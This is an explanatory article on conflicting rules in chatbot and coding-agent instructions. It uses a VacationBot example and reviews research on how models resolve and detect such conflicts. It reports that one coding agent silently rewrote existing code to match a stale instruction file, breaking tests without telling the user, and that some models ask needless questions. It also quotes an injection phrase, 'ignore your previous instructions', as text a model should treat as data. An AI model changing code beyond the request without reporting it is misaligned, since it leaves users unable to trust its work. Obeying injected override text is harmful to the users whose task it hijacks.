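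A smaller experiment in ConInstruct separated the effect of a requirement's position from the effect of its content. It used 100 conflicts about content, 100 about keywords and 100 about phrases, and placed the new requirement either before or after the one it contradicted. Models followed each requirement more often when it came second, which shows a preference for the later rule, at least in these three kinds of conflict. The experiment didn't include conflicts about length, which are the most similar to the conflict between "at least ten" and "only one".

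Users can't rely on this tendency. VacationBot alternated between rules 1 and 2 even though rule 2 came later, and McMillan found no detectable effect from a contradictory instruction in a second file.

If a user adds each new rule at the bottom of the list, a chatbot that favors later rules will often do the right thing, because the newest rule reflects what she wanted most recently. But if rule 2 always won, VacationBot would suggest only one hotel even when its author was still browsing.

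### When the rule is out of date

A rule can also contradict existing code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tests what coding agents do when a project's instruction file conflicts with its code. For example, the file might specify one format for progress messages after the team has moved all its code to a different one.

They built 40 small projects with such mismatches and asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, to add a feature to each. Each feature involved four or five choices between the convention in the file and the one in the code. They covered 16 kinds of convention and put each option sometimes in the file and sometimes in the code, so an agent's own preferences couldn't explain the result.

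| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Runs that named the mismatch | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Both agents mostly followed the outdated file, but Claude Code nearly always told the user that the file contradicted the code, while Codex CLI almost never did. When Codex CLI rewrote existing code, the project's original tests then failed in 17 of 20 runs. The agents used different models (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol) as well as different software, so the experiment doesn't show which accounts for the difference.

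This was a conflict between a rule and existing code, not between two rules. Xu and Wu argue that the agent followed the file because its software presents the file to the model as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as the output of a tool, and developers train models to give instructions more weight than tool output. That is plausible, but an agent might also prefer an explicit command to an unexplained example of what programmers had done before, whichever way each arrives. Neither explanation explains how a chatbot would choose between rules 1 and 2, because both are explicit commands in the same list.

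In the second half of the experiment, which is more relevant to a rule list, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file. It told the agent to follow the code whenever it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and both agents reported the conflicts in all 160 runs. So current models can follow a stated order of priority when it covers the exact conflict they encounter. Because every project contained a mismatch, the experiment could not measure how often the added sentence would lead to false reports.

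### Two rules with the same rank

Developers train models to follow an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy. In Kariyappa and Suh's version, the order from highest to lowest is the system prompt, the user's messages, earlier conversation, and text returned by tools. OpenAI also has developer messages, which come from people who build applications on its models. The hierarchy is mainly for security. If a web page contains the words "ignore your previous instructions", the model should treat them as text and continue its task.

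Kariyappa and Suh define which instructions a model should obey after it has applied the ranking:

active instructions = all instructions − those that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction

Suppose VacationBot's system prompt contains both rules about recommendations and a user writes, "Ignore your rules about recommendations." Her message conflicts with higher-ranked instructions, so the formula removes it. Rules 1 and 2 also conflict, but neither ranks above the other, so both stay. The model should then satisfy all the active instructions, which is impossible. Even a model that applied the hierarchy perfectly would have no basis for choosing between recommending one hotel and recommending ten.

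Better enforcement doesn't solve this either. Kariyappa and Suh reduced violations of the hierarchy by having the model check its draft against higher-ranked instructions and rewrite it if necessary. The same check could flag a reply with one hotel for breaking rule 1, but the rewritten reply, with ten hotels, would break rule 2.

Another reason the hierarchy fits a user's own preferences poorly is that it assumes instructions at different levels come from different people who deserve different amounts of trust. If a user's rules are in the system prompt and her chat request for three hotels conflicts with one of those rules, a strict ranking favours the old rule, even though she wrote both and almost certainly wants three hotels.

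Storing rules in separate places doesn't necessarily give one set priority over another. Claude Code can read one set of rules for all of a user's projects and another for the current project. It loads the project's rules second, but Anthropic says that neither set overrides the other and that Claude may follow either if they conflict.

### Contradictions in the developers' own principles

The principles that companies write for their own models can also contradict each other. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that put the spec's principles in conflict.

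Researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. A model then scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement among the twelve models. They reasoned that where a specification is unclear, models trained on it will have learned different things.

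Three judge models then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. By majority verdict, all five answers broke or might have broken the spec on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all fail, the fault may lie with the principles. In one example, the user asked for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate uses in research. Answers that gave the information broke the safety principles, and refusals broke the principle of assuming good intentions.

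The percentages are only a rough guide to how many contradictions the spec contains. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they read a principle differently. In some cases, the problem was a vague principle rather than a contradiction. In one example, two answers about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions both failed a requirement to be objective, though it isn't obvious what an objective answer would have been.

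OpenAI uses these principles in training, so they shape the model before anyone talks to it. When they clash, the model may have received inconsistent feedback, which then affects how it behaves. A user's rules, by contrast, are sentences in the prompt. The model can see both rules when it replies, so it can mention the contradiction, and the user can delete one and see the effect in the next chat. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a professionally written list can contain principles that seem compatible until a particular request brings them into conflict, but because of these differences, they don't predict how VacationBot will handle rules 1 and 2.

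### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that if two instructions contradict each other, "Claude may pick one arbitrarily." It advises them to review their instruction files periodically for outdated or conflicting text, and Claude Code has a command that reviews the files and proposes edits. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) lists conflicting instructions among six common faults in these files and warns that a small change in the prompt can alter what the agent does. The paper quotes Anthropic's statement as support, so the two sources aren't independent.

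An arbitrary choice between two rules can still be predictable. If a model usually follows the later rule, someone who knows about that tendency can predict fairly well what it will do. But the order of the rules may have nothing to do with which one the user cares about more, so the choice is arbitrary from her point of view.

OpenAI similarly warned in a tip sheet for programmers that GPT-5 models can struggle with vague or conflicting instructions, especially in rule files, and called this a side effect of following instructions better. That makes sense if an older model ignored one of the rules, so nobody noticed the contradiction. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI suggested checking for conflicting instructions when the model behaves in unwanted ways.

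Later guides are more specific about wording. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping words like "always", "never" and "only" for requirements that have no exceptions, and describing how to decide in other cases. By that standard, rule 2 shouldn't say "only", because its author didn't want a single recommendation every time he used the word "recommend". The guide also includes sample instructions for the model to ask a question only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk, and to keep the question narrow.

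OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises people to tell the model which important ambiguities it should ask about. But it warns that repeating instructions like "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe, expected actions. All of this guidance is for programmers, and neither company gives measurements of how its models handle contradictory rules. Removing contradictions is still sound advice, since none of the evidence suggests that leaving them in helps.

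### Ask, guess, or guess and say so

He and colleagues consider asking the best response to a conflict because it leaves the decision to the user. For an ordinary chatbot, this is often too strict. Asking is worthwhile when

*q* × *W* > *A*

where *q* is the chance that the chatbot would guess wrong, *W* is the cost of a wrong guess, and *A* is the cost of answering a question. If VacationBot gives one hotel to someone who wanted ten, she has to write one more message. If it asks first, she also has to write one more message. With *W* and *A* about equal, a guess that is right half the time costs half as much as asking. The balance changes if the chatbot is about to book a hotel that doesn't give refunds.

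The calculation assumes that the user will notice a wrong guess. She can see that she has one hotel instead of ten. But if one of her rules is to mention visa requirements and another is to stay within 20 words, and the chatbot silently leaves out the visa requirements, she may not find out until she is at the airport.

A chatbot that asks about contradictions can also waste the user's time with needless questions. Suppose a contradiction matters in 5 of every 100 messages, and a chatbot with a rule about asking behaves as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in ConInstruct. It would ask about four of the five contradictions, but it would also ask questions on 21 of the other 95 messages. Roughly five out of six questions would be needless, and the user would probably start answering them without much thought. Newer models may do better, but the 26 false alarms from Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that the problem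 remained in late 2025.

Also, unless the user changes her rules or the product remembers her answer, the answer settles the conflict only for the current conversation, and the chatbot may ask the same question in the next one.

If the chatbot silently guesses which rule to follow, it avoids interrupting its user, and if it always favours the same rule, she can at least learn what to expect. But she may not realise that the other rule has no effect. Silently alternating between the rules is worse because she can't predict which one the chatbot will follow.

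For most conflicts in a chatbot's rule list, choosing one rule and saying so is the better compromise. The user gets her answer immediately and finds out which rules to fix, and a false alarm adds only one unnecessary sentence. Models rarely do this on their own, as the 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows, but the coding agents in Xu and Wu's experiment did it reliably when told to. A user could add a rule like "If two of my rules conflict, follow the more specific one and name the other in one sentence." This is less precise than the sentence Xu and Wu tested, because the chatbot has to work out which rule is more specific, and none of these studies tested it on a user's own list. The new rule can also conflict with the others. Under VacationBot's 20-word limit, for instance, the notice could take up most of the reply, so the bot's author would have to exempt it.

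## Finding conflicts when a new rule is added

A rule that tells the chatbot to report conflicts helps only once a question makes two conflicting rules apply. A conflict is easier to deal with before the user saves the new rule, while she still remembers what she wants from it. Petridis and colleagues proposed, but didn't build or test, a method in which a language model compares the principles in pairs, reports any two that conflict, and suggests a solution. They thought this would matter most when several people write rules for the same chatbot.

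### Comparing every pair

A list of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which comes to 45 for 10 rules and 1,225 for 50. Checking a new rule takes much less work than checking the whole list, because the model only has to compare it with the *n* rules already there. A 50th rule takes 49 comparisons. Checking each rule as it is added still takes 1,225 comparisons in total for 50 rules, but never more than 49 at once. A user who rewords an old rule should have it compared with all the others again. Comparing pairs can't reveal conflicts that arise only when three rules are combined.

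Language models are cheap enough that even 1,225 comparisons need not cost much. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose that 5 of the 1,225 pairs really conflict, and that the model detects 90% of real conflicts but also flags 5% of the harmless pairs. These rates are invented, but they give an idea of the scale:

true flags = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false flags = 1,220 × 0.05 = 61

The model classifies about 95% of the pairs of rules correctly, but only about one in 15 of the pairs it flags is a real conflict, because real conflicts are so rare. For half the flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 0.4% of the pairs that don't conflict.

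At the same rates, checking one new rule against 49 old ones produces two or three false flags on average. The share of flags that are false is just as high, but a user can read three flags in a minute and may give up on a list of 65.

She could also ask the model twice and keep only the pairs flagged both times. If its errors were independent, this would leave about 3 false flags and 4 true ones from the full list of 50. But a model that misreads a pair once will probably misread it the same way again, so the improvement would be smaller.

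Published detectors give some idea of how often a flagged conflict is real. Dos Santos and colleagues searched the instruction files of coding agents for conflicting instructions and flagged 28 cases. One of the researchers checked them by hand and confirmed 16, or 57%. In one confirmed case, the same file gave two different folders for new components. The 57% rate is far higher than one in 15, but it depends on how common conflicts are in the material, so a user can't expect the same rate from her own list. It also leaves out any conflicts that the search missed.

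### How SemanticCommit narrows the search

*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes SemanticCommit, a tool for adding new information to a list that an AI system relies on, such as a rule file, a chatbot's saved memories or a game's design document. The tool avoids comparing the new item with everything on the list.

It starts by building a knowledge graph, which is a network of the people, things and concepts that the list mentions. A language model reads each item, picks out these entities and records how they relate to each other. Each entity keeps a link to the item it came from. When the user adds a new item, the tool works through four steps:

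1. It ranks the entities in the graph by how closely they are connected to the new item, using a version of PageRank, a method originally developed for ranking web pages.
2. It retrieves the old items linked to the highest-ranked entities.
3. It gives a language model the new item and one retrieved item at a time. The model explains its reasoning and then answers "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".
4. It highlights conflicts in red and ambiguous cases in pink, and shows the reasoning when the user hovers over an item.

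The user can stop there and edit the list herself, or ask the model to propose changes to the flagged items.

The graph should catch connections that a search for similar wording would miss. Suppose the design document for a 3D game says that enemies sneak up on the player from outside her field of view, and the designer now wants a 2D game seen from above. The two items share few words, but they may conflict because a player who sees the whole scene from above may no longer have a blind spot.

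Finding some conflicts also takes general knowledge. In one example, a student had just invested in cryptocurrency, but an older memory recorded that he liked Warren Buffett's investment strategies. SemanticCommit flagged that memory because Buffett avoids cryptocurrency, which the researchers hadn't known. But a person can admire Buffett and still buy bitcoin, so a user might reasonably call this a false alarm.

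The tool labels items "ambiguous" when they seem to contradict each other but could both be true with more context, so the label doesn't mean a soft conflict. For example, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" could both be true if there were two boats.

This method may work poorly for some chatbot rules. VacationBot's rule 6 limits replies to 20 words, so it affects every recommendation, but it mentions neither hotels nor recommendations. A graph built from the entities in each rule might not connect it to rule 1, which requires at least ten recommendations. It is therefore safer to compare each new rule with all the unconditional rules as well as those the filter selects. For a list of 50 rules, the user can skip the filter and compare the new rule with all of them.

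### More conflicts found, and more false alarms

Vaithilingam and colleagues tested SemanticCommit on two game design documents, the financial memories of a fictional student, and a set of rules for Cursor, a programming tool. Each list had 30 to 65 items. They prepared 78 changes. Most conflicted with only a few items, but one conflicted with 25.

The SemanticCommit paper compares its system with two simpler methods. One gave the model the whole list and asked which items conflicted with the change. The other, based on an earlier tool called InkSync, asked the model to write find-and-replace edits. SemanticCommit's recall, the share of real conflicts it found, was 1.6 times that of the whole-list method and 2.2 times that of InkSync. But the whole-list method's precision, the share of its flags that were real conflicts, was 1.6 times SemanticCommit's. The two scored about the same on F1,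 which combines recall and precision.

The graph may not be the reason for the higher recall. The whole-list prompt counted only direct contradictions between the new information and the list, while SemanticCommit's prompt also counted indirect ones. That difference alone would raise recall and lower precision. The researchers had also refined SemanticCommit's prompt on the two game documents, which supplied more than half of the 78 changes. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now old.

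A 2023 experiment cited by Vaithilingam and colleagues provides some further evidence against giving a model the whole list at once. ChatGPT looked for inconsistencies in software requirements and coped with short documents, but its performance dropped quickly on longer ones. A current model could probably handle a longer list, but asking about each old rule separately is an easy precaution.

### Looking for conflicts before changing anything

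The researchers also asked 12 people to try SemanticCommit and Canvas, a document editor in ChatGPT. With each tool, participants made three changes to a list of 30 items, either the document for the game set on Mars or the student's financial memories.

In SemanticCommit, six participants always began by flagging conflicts without changing anything, and five of them then edited only individual items. Five others had the tool flag conflicts and propose changes in one step, then reviewed the result. In Canvas, eight participants mainly gave instructions for the whole document.

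Canvas failed to detect any conflicts on 18 occasions, and in nine of these the participant accepted the result without checking further. Canvas also made drastic changes in eight cases, sometimes replacing the whole document. Nine of the 12 participants said SemanticCommit was better at identifying conflicts.

Participants took longer with SemanticCommit than with Canvas, averaging 5 minutes 41 seconds per change compared with 4 minutes 7 seconds. They did not report a significantly higher workload, which surprised the researchers because SemanticCommit required more manual review. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Five people ran out of time on one change with SemanticCommit, and four did with Canvas.

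The study doesn't show how many conflicts people repaired correctly. It used realistic tasks instead of ones with a precise answer key, partly because people disagree about what counts as a conflict. It also didn't test whether an AI system behaved better with the edited lists.

Eight participants in the SemanticCommit study said they didn't trust AI to make changes without checking them, but five skipped parts of the document that the tool hadn't flagged. Even a careful user may not notice a conflict that the tool misses. Pilot participants wanted it to miss as few conflicts as possible, and said they could quickly skim and dismiss false alarms. That preference makes sense when adding one item to a list of 30, but it would be less practical for a full check of 50 rules that produces 61 false flags.

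Vaithilingam and colleagues suggest asking several models about each item and using the number that agree to measure how serious the conflict is. This would also help with false alarms if the models don't all make the same mistakes.

### Sorting rules by what they require and forbid

Another way to reduce the number of comparisons is to label the rules first. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, divided the 1,490-line system prompt of Claude Code into 56 blocks and gave each block several labels, including its scope (the topics or tools it covers) and whether it requires something, forbids something, offers guidance or gives information.

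Arbiter has five checks. They look for:

- one block that requires what another forbids
- blocks that cover the same ground
- unclear priorities
- dependencies that the prompt doesn't state
- text repeated word for word

An ordinary program can search for repeated text and priority markers, while the other checks use a language model. Before running a check, Arbiter filters out pairs that can't be relevant, such as those with no topic in common.

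Mason counts about 15,680 possible comparisons (56 × 56 × 5), but this counts each pair twice and compares each block with itself. Counting each pair once gives 1,540 pairs and 7,700 comparisons. The filters leave between 100 and 200.

The analysis identified 21 problems: 4 direct contradictions, 13 overlaps, 2 unclear priorities and 2 unstated dependencies. All four contradictions concerned TodoWrite, the agent's to-do list tool. The general instructions required the agent to always use it, but the instructions for saving and submitting code changes prohibited it. A person would probably read the ban as an exception for those tasks, and a model may do the same.

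The overlaps were less serious. For example, the prompt had three instructions for the agent to read a file before editing it, each worded slightly differently. They are consistent for now, but someone who edits only one of them could create a conflict.

Mason estimates that a program could have found 20 of the 21 problems without a language model, but that estimate depends on already having the labels. Labelling is much of the work, because someone who has labelled one block as requiring TodoWrite and another as forbidding it has nearly found the contradiction.

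Arbiter's labels would need some changes for VacationBot. Rule 1 requires at least ten recommendations and rule 2 requires only one. Because both are requirements, a check for requirements that clash with prohibitions could miss the conflict. The word "only" in rule 2 also prohibits giving more than one, but someone labelling the rule quickly might not notice. Recording any number that a rule sets would help, because "at least ten" and "only one" would then appear next to each other.

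*Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes a similar filter that compares only rules sharing a category tag. A language model then labels each pair as duplicate, overlapping, conflicting or independent, or marks one rule as a more specific version of the other. If rules 1 and 2 shared a tag for the number of recommendations, the filter would compare them. But if rule 6 had only a tag for length, the filter would not compare it with rule 1. Like the knowledge graph, this filter could miss conflicts with rules that apply to every reply.

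### What Mason corrected

Arbiter's results depend on one person's labels. Mason used the same 21 problems as both the result and the answer key, so there is no separate measure of how many real conflicts the method misses or how many harmless pairs it flags. The study examined only the prompt's text, so it doesn't show whether any of the contradictions made Claude Code behave worse.

Mason also tried a more open-ended method on the prompts of Claude Code and two other coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. A series of language models read each prompt and noted anything interesting. Each model received the earlier findings and an instruction not to repeat them. This produced 152 findings for about $0.27 in fees.

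In October 2026, Mason corrected three statements about this method. Nobody had recorded a verdict on each finding, although the original March paper said that people had reviewed them. The models also could not have confirmed one another's findings, as the paper claimed they had, because they were told not to repeat earlier ones. The search stopped after three models in a row saw no need to continue only for Claude Code, but the paper had described this as the general rule. Mason now treats the claim that different models find different kinds of problem as a hypothesis, because one model told not to repeat itself might produce the same variety.

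These corrections don't affect the 21 labelled problems, but they leave it unclear how many of the 152 findings are real. A reader can check some of the findings directly. For example, Gemini CLI's prompt required a sentence of explanation before every tool call and also limited output to fewer than three lines. Whether an agent can satisfy both depends on how many tool calls the task needs.

Mason and colleagues found that the same models detected most contradictions when asked but seldom mentioned them while carrying out a task. A separate request therefore seems to matter more than a separate model, although Mason argues that a model working under contradictory instructions can't also detect the contradiction. A user can ask her usual chatbot to check her list of rules for conflicts, as long as she asks directly.

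### A conflict needs a situation

Two rules with incompatible requirements don't conflict unless some message triggers both. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, build this into their definition. They divide each rule into a condition *P*, which determines when it applies, and a requirement *Q*, which the reply must then meet. Leaving aside some details about context and authority, rules *i* and *j* are inconsistent if there is a situation *s* in which

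*P*ᵢ(*s*) and *P*ⱼ(*s*) are both true, but no reply satisfies both *Q*ᵢ(*s*) and *Q*ⱼ(*s*)

For VacationBot's rules 1 and 2, a request to recommend a hotel is such a situation, but a question about the weather isn't.

Suppose rule 1 applied only to requests for a list of options, and rule 2 only to requests for a final choice. The rules would still require different numbers of recommendations (ten and one), so a detector that compared only the requirements would flag them. A detector that also had to provide an example would need a message that asks for both a list and a final choice. The user could then decide whether she would ever send such a message.

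Xie and colleagues used this definition to check OpenAI's Model Spec. Their tool, VeriSpec, extracted 405 rules, which make more than 80,000 pairs. VeriSpec grouped related rules with the same level of authority into 32 sets of 5 to 26 rules. For each conflict it reported, a language model had to describe a specific situation, explain why both rules applied and why no reply could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

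One conflict involved editing code. The Model Spec tells models not to change parts of a text that the user hasn't asked them to change, but it also says that code intended for use should normally run without syntax errors. If a user submits broken code, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code in reply, the model has to either leave the error or make a change the user didn't request. The rules are in different parts of the document and concern different subjects, so neither looks faulty when read alone.

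VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers judged five of them, or 38%, to be real. It found more real conflicts than any of the five other methods they tried on the same document, and a larger share of its reports were real. Nobody knows how many conflicts it missed. Each confirmed conflict cost about $11. OpenAI responded positively and began internal discussions, but that doesn't mean it agreed with all five.

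Many other detectors translate rules into a formal language so a program can search for contradictions. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model to one such detector. When the program finds a conflict, the language model describes a scenario that would cause it and suggests adding, combining, removing or changing rules.

Xie and colleagues object that formal languages lose distinctions such as those between "may", "should" and "must". Rules like "Consider what the user said earlier" would be even harder to translate. Most users are better off keeping their rules in plain language and asking the model for a scenario in which the rules conflict.

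### Reading the rules and trying them out

A detector that checks the text of the rules can find a conflict before anyone encounters it, but the user has to send a message that triggers both rules to see what the chatbot will do.

Xie and colleagues prefer checking the specification's text to comparing models, because models can behave differently as a result of their training rather than a fault in the specification. A real fault can also go unnoticed if every model handles it the same way. These are good objections, but they matter less to someone with a single chatbot, who cares mainly about its replies. If that person wants ten hotels and VacationBot always recommends one, they have a problem whether or not other models do the same.

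There is also some evidence that reading the rules isn't enough. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) studied rules for models that write code. Requirements often leave small questions open, such as whether a function should count from zero or one. For each question, Mitsui recorded an input and the result a person had chosen for it. Anyone could later rerun the input to check that the code still followed that decision.

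In one case, a rule had no stated scope, and the model applied it so broadly that it overturned a different recorded decision. The wording of the two rules didn't overlap. When Mitsui asked two models to reconcile the rules by reading them, they found no problem in any of five attempts. Rerunning the recorded input immediately showed that the earlier decision had been overturned.

The study shows that a model can repeatedly miss a conflict that a simple test reveals. It doesn't show how often reading the rules fails to reveal such conflicts, because it found only one pair of conflicting rules, in two tasks, and Mitsui tried to produce more and couldn't.

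A user can keep similar records for her chatbot by saving a test message with each rule and a note of what a good reply should contain. For rule 1, the message might be "What dog-friendly hotels are there in the Bay Area?" and the note might be "at least ten hotels". If the bot recommends only one hotel after she adds rule 2, the reply fails the test for rule 1. She can then remove rule 2 and send the message again to confirm that it caused the failure.

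Because a chatbot's replies vary, a user should try each message more than once. With 49 old rules and three replies for each, she would have 147 replies to read, which is too many to check by hand every time she adds a rule. She would do better to test the rules that a model flags as possible conflicts, plus a few she especially cares about.

Saved messages can miss conflicts too. If the message for rule 1 were "Give me ten ideas for a holiday in Portugal", the bot might follow that request and ignore rule 2, so the test would pass even though the rules conflict in other conversations. Situations that a model invents while reading the rules can therefore usefully supplement the user's own messages.

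### Seeing which rules apply when

Petridis and colleagues suggested that a state diagram might prevent conflicts better than comparing pairs of principles. The diagram would show the stages of a conversation and how the bot responds at each one. For VacationBot, the stages could include learning about the user, showing her some options and helping her choose. The diagram could also show the conditions for moving from one stage to another.

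Unlike a flat list, this would show the rules in the situations where they apply. If the person who wrote rules 1 and 2 had placed each rule at the stage he wrote it for, he might have noticed that neither rule's wording limited it to that stage.

A table of typical messages gives a similar overview with less work. This one uses the six VacationBot rules:

| Message | Rules that apply | Combined effect |
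|---|---|---|
| What is the weather like in Lisbon? | 6 | An answer in at most 20 words |
| Plan a weekend in Lisbon for me. | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Questions about budget and interests before any plan, in at most 20 words |
| Recommend some dog-friendly hotels in the Bay Area. | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | At least ten hotels but only one, after a question about budget |
| Which of these ten hotels do you recommend? | 1, 2, 5, 6 | At least ten recommendations but only one |

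The table makes it easy to see that rules 1 and 2 conflict and that rule 6 affects every message. To add a new rule, the author only has to decide which rows it belongs in and read the other rules there.

Neither format can cover everything in a long list. Ten independent true-or-false conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a readable diagram. The author has to choose which situations to include, and may leave out one in which two rules conflict. Petridis and colleagues didn't build the diagram, so there is no evidence yet about whether it helps people write compatible rules.

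### Checking one new rule

Someone adding a rule to her own chatbot can combine these methods in a few minutes:

1. Write down when the new rule should apply, and save a message that should trigger it.
2. Open a new chat with custom instructions and memory turned off. Otherwise the old rules will affect the check, and a 20-word limit would leave little room for an explanation.
3. Paste in the old rules and the new one. Ask the model to compare the new rule with each old rule separately. For every conflict, it should write a realistic message that triggers both rules and explain why no reply could satisfy them.
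4. Dismiss any conflict if the message is one she would never send, or if she can think of a reply that satisfies both rules.
5. Turn the chatbot's rules back on, including the new one, and send the remaining messages several times, each in a new chat.

Step 3 covers only hard conflicts. To find soft ones, she can also ask which old rules the new rule would make harder to follow, but this will probably produce many more false alarms.

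None of the studies here tested a detector on rules that users had written for their own chatbots. The closest are the Cursor rules and the fictional student's memories used to test SemanticCommit. A user can roughly gauge how well the check works on her list by adding a few rules that she knows contradict old ones and seeing whether the model finds the conflicts. If it misses some, she should rely more on her saved messages.

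## Rewriting conflicting rules, merging duplicates and shortening the list

A user who finds that two rules conflict has to change at least one of them. A list that has grown for a year may also contain duplicates and rules that would work better outside the prompt. Researchers have counted such problems in the instruction files of coding agents, the best-documented long lists.

### What needs repair in real lists

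Many software projects keep several instruction files because different agents read different ones. Claude Code, for example, reads CLAUDE.md, while many other agents read AGENTS.md. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) collected 3,387 such files from 1,000 projects. They matched sections on the same topic from different files in the same project, and two people compared 386 of the pairs.

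| Relation between the two sections | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same guidance in different words | 126 | 32.6% |
| Different but compatible guidance | 198 | 51.3% |
| Guidance that would make an agent act differently | 62 | 16.1% |
| Guidance that no agent could follow together | 0 | 0% |

Dos Santos and colleagues, by contrast, confirmed conflicting instructions in 16 of the 100 files they examined. The results differ partly because they counted files instead of pairs. A file with 50 rules contains 1,225 pairs, and it counts as conflicting if just one of them is contradictory. If every file were that long, only about one pair in 7,000 would be contradictory. Sections on the same topic are more likely to clash than random rules, but even at ten times that rate, finding none in 386 pairs would be unsurprising. Half of the matched sections also covered different parts of the project,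 so they didn't apply to the same work.

In Dawarich, a location-tracking app, one file tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with a tool called Prettier, and the other requires Biome. This causes little trouble while each agent reads only its own file. If someone combined the two files in each of the 62 divergent pairs into one prompt, many of the pairs would probably become hard conflicts. A chatbot user can easily end up in that position, because her account-wide instructions and a project's instructions may both apply to the same chat.

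Most software projects avoid the problem by keeping only one text. For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular projects and found both kinds of file in 2,388. In 1,722 of these, one file pointed to the other, while 598 kept two separate texts.

Conflicts were concentrated in long files. Figures from dos Santos and colleagues on how often problems occur together imply that 13 of the 42 files with at least 200 lines contained conflicting instructions, compared with 3 of the 58 shorter ones. This is consistent with the chance of a conflict growing with the number of pairs of instructions, although long files may also differ in other ways, such as having more authors.

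Files get long because people rarely remove anything. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) classified the purpose of 504 changes to rule files for programming tools such as Cursor. Developers added a rule in 318 cases, reworded one in 160 and deleted one in 26. They made only nine changes to clear out obsolete or redundant rules. Even when correcting the agent's mistakes, they added a rule in 22 of 32 cases and edited an existing one in seven. Shanto and colleagues found a similar pattern in section headings, with about four added for every one removed.

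None of these lists belonged to chatbot users, so the exact rates may be different for users' lists. Chatbot users probably share the habit of adding rules, since half of the projects that Cai and colleagues studied had a single contributor, and the VacationBot rules grew in the same way.

### Four repairs for a hard conflict

Adding a condition makes sense when both rules are right but in different situations, as with VacationBot's rules 1 and 2. Developers often do this, and Zarzycki estimates that 54% of projects with instruction files state an exception to at least one rule. But the chatbot then has to recognise when the condition holds, and the models that Qi and colleagues tested often got this wrong.

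Setting a priority is better when both rules apply to the same reply and one matters more. A user who has a 20-word limit but needs to know about visas could write "Mention visa requirements even if the reply goes over 20 words." Xu and Wu's coding agents followed a stated priority in 91% of choices, though that priority addressed the exact conflict they faced. A priority would work poorly for rules 1 and 2, because the lower-priority rule would have no effect.

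Deleting the older of two conflicting rules is the simplest repair, and the only one that always shortens the list. It is right when the user has changed her mind, for example if she was a vegetarian last year and now eats fish. But a rule's age alone is a poor reason to delete it, because an old rule may protect against a problem that hasn't come up lately.

An old rule is easier to judge if its author recorded why she wrote it. Zarzycki found that 74% of directives in instruction files gave no reason, and only about one project in ten cited an incident or other evidence for any of its rules. These figures come from a language model's labels, which a person checked only on a small sample. A user can keep the date and reason for each rule in a separate note so they don't take up space in the prompt.

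Sometimes only the author can resolve the conflict. In the study by Petridis and colleagues, one participant asked FoodBot which pizzeria on a list had the best thin crust. It named one, and he disliked the reply because it included nothing about the others. VacationBot's author asked a very similar question and wanted that kind of answer. A model couldn't have inferred this difference in preference from the wording of their questions alone.

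Petridis and colleagues suggest that a model could ask a rule's author clarifying questions and update the rule from her answers. This takes some of her time, but she only has to answer once. It also leaves the decision with her, and most people who tried SemanticCommit said they wouldn't trust AI to make changes that they hadn't checked.

### Turning rules 1 and 2 into one rule

VacationBot's author used the word "recommendation" for two different things. A clearer rule would be:

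"If I ask for options, list ten. If I ask you to choose, name one."

This version is no longer than the two rules it replaces. The table shows what each version requires for five messages, assuming that rule 1 literally applies to every reply.

| Message | Rules 1 and 2 | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend some dog-friendly hotels in the Bay Area. | At least ten, but only one | Ten |
| Which of these ten hotels do you recommend? | At least ten, but only one | One |
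| List some hotels and tell me which you would pick. | At least ten, but only one | Ten, with one named as the choice |
| Can you recommend a dog-friendly hotel in San Francisco? | At least ten, but only one | Unclear |
| What is the weather like in Lisbon? | At least ten | No recommendations |

The fourth message could be a request for options or for a choice, so the author could add "If you can't tell which I want, name one and offer more." If the bot guesses wrong, he only has to send one more message. A bot told to list ten hotels in a village with four may also pad the list with unsuitable places or invent some. Changing the rule to "List ten, or fewer if fewer fit" would prevent that.

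The new rule still conflicts with rules 3 and 6, as rule 1 did. Rule 6 needs an exception for lists. Changing the new rule to "list ten once you know my budget" lets the bot ask its question first.

Nobody has tested this wording, so the author should send each message several times in new chats. If VacationBot now gives ten hotels when he asks it to choose, it is applying the condition incorrectly, and adding an example of each kind of request may help.

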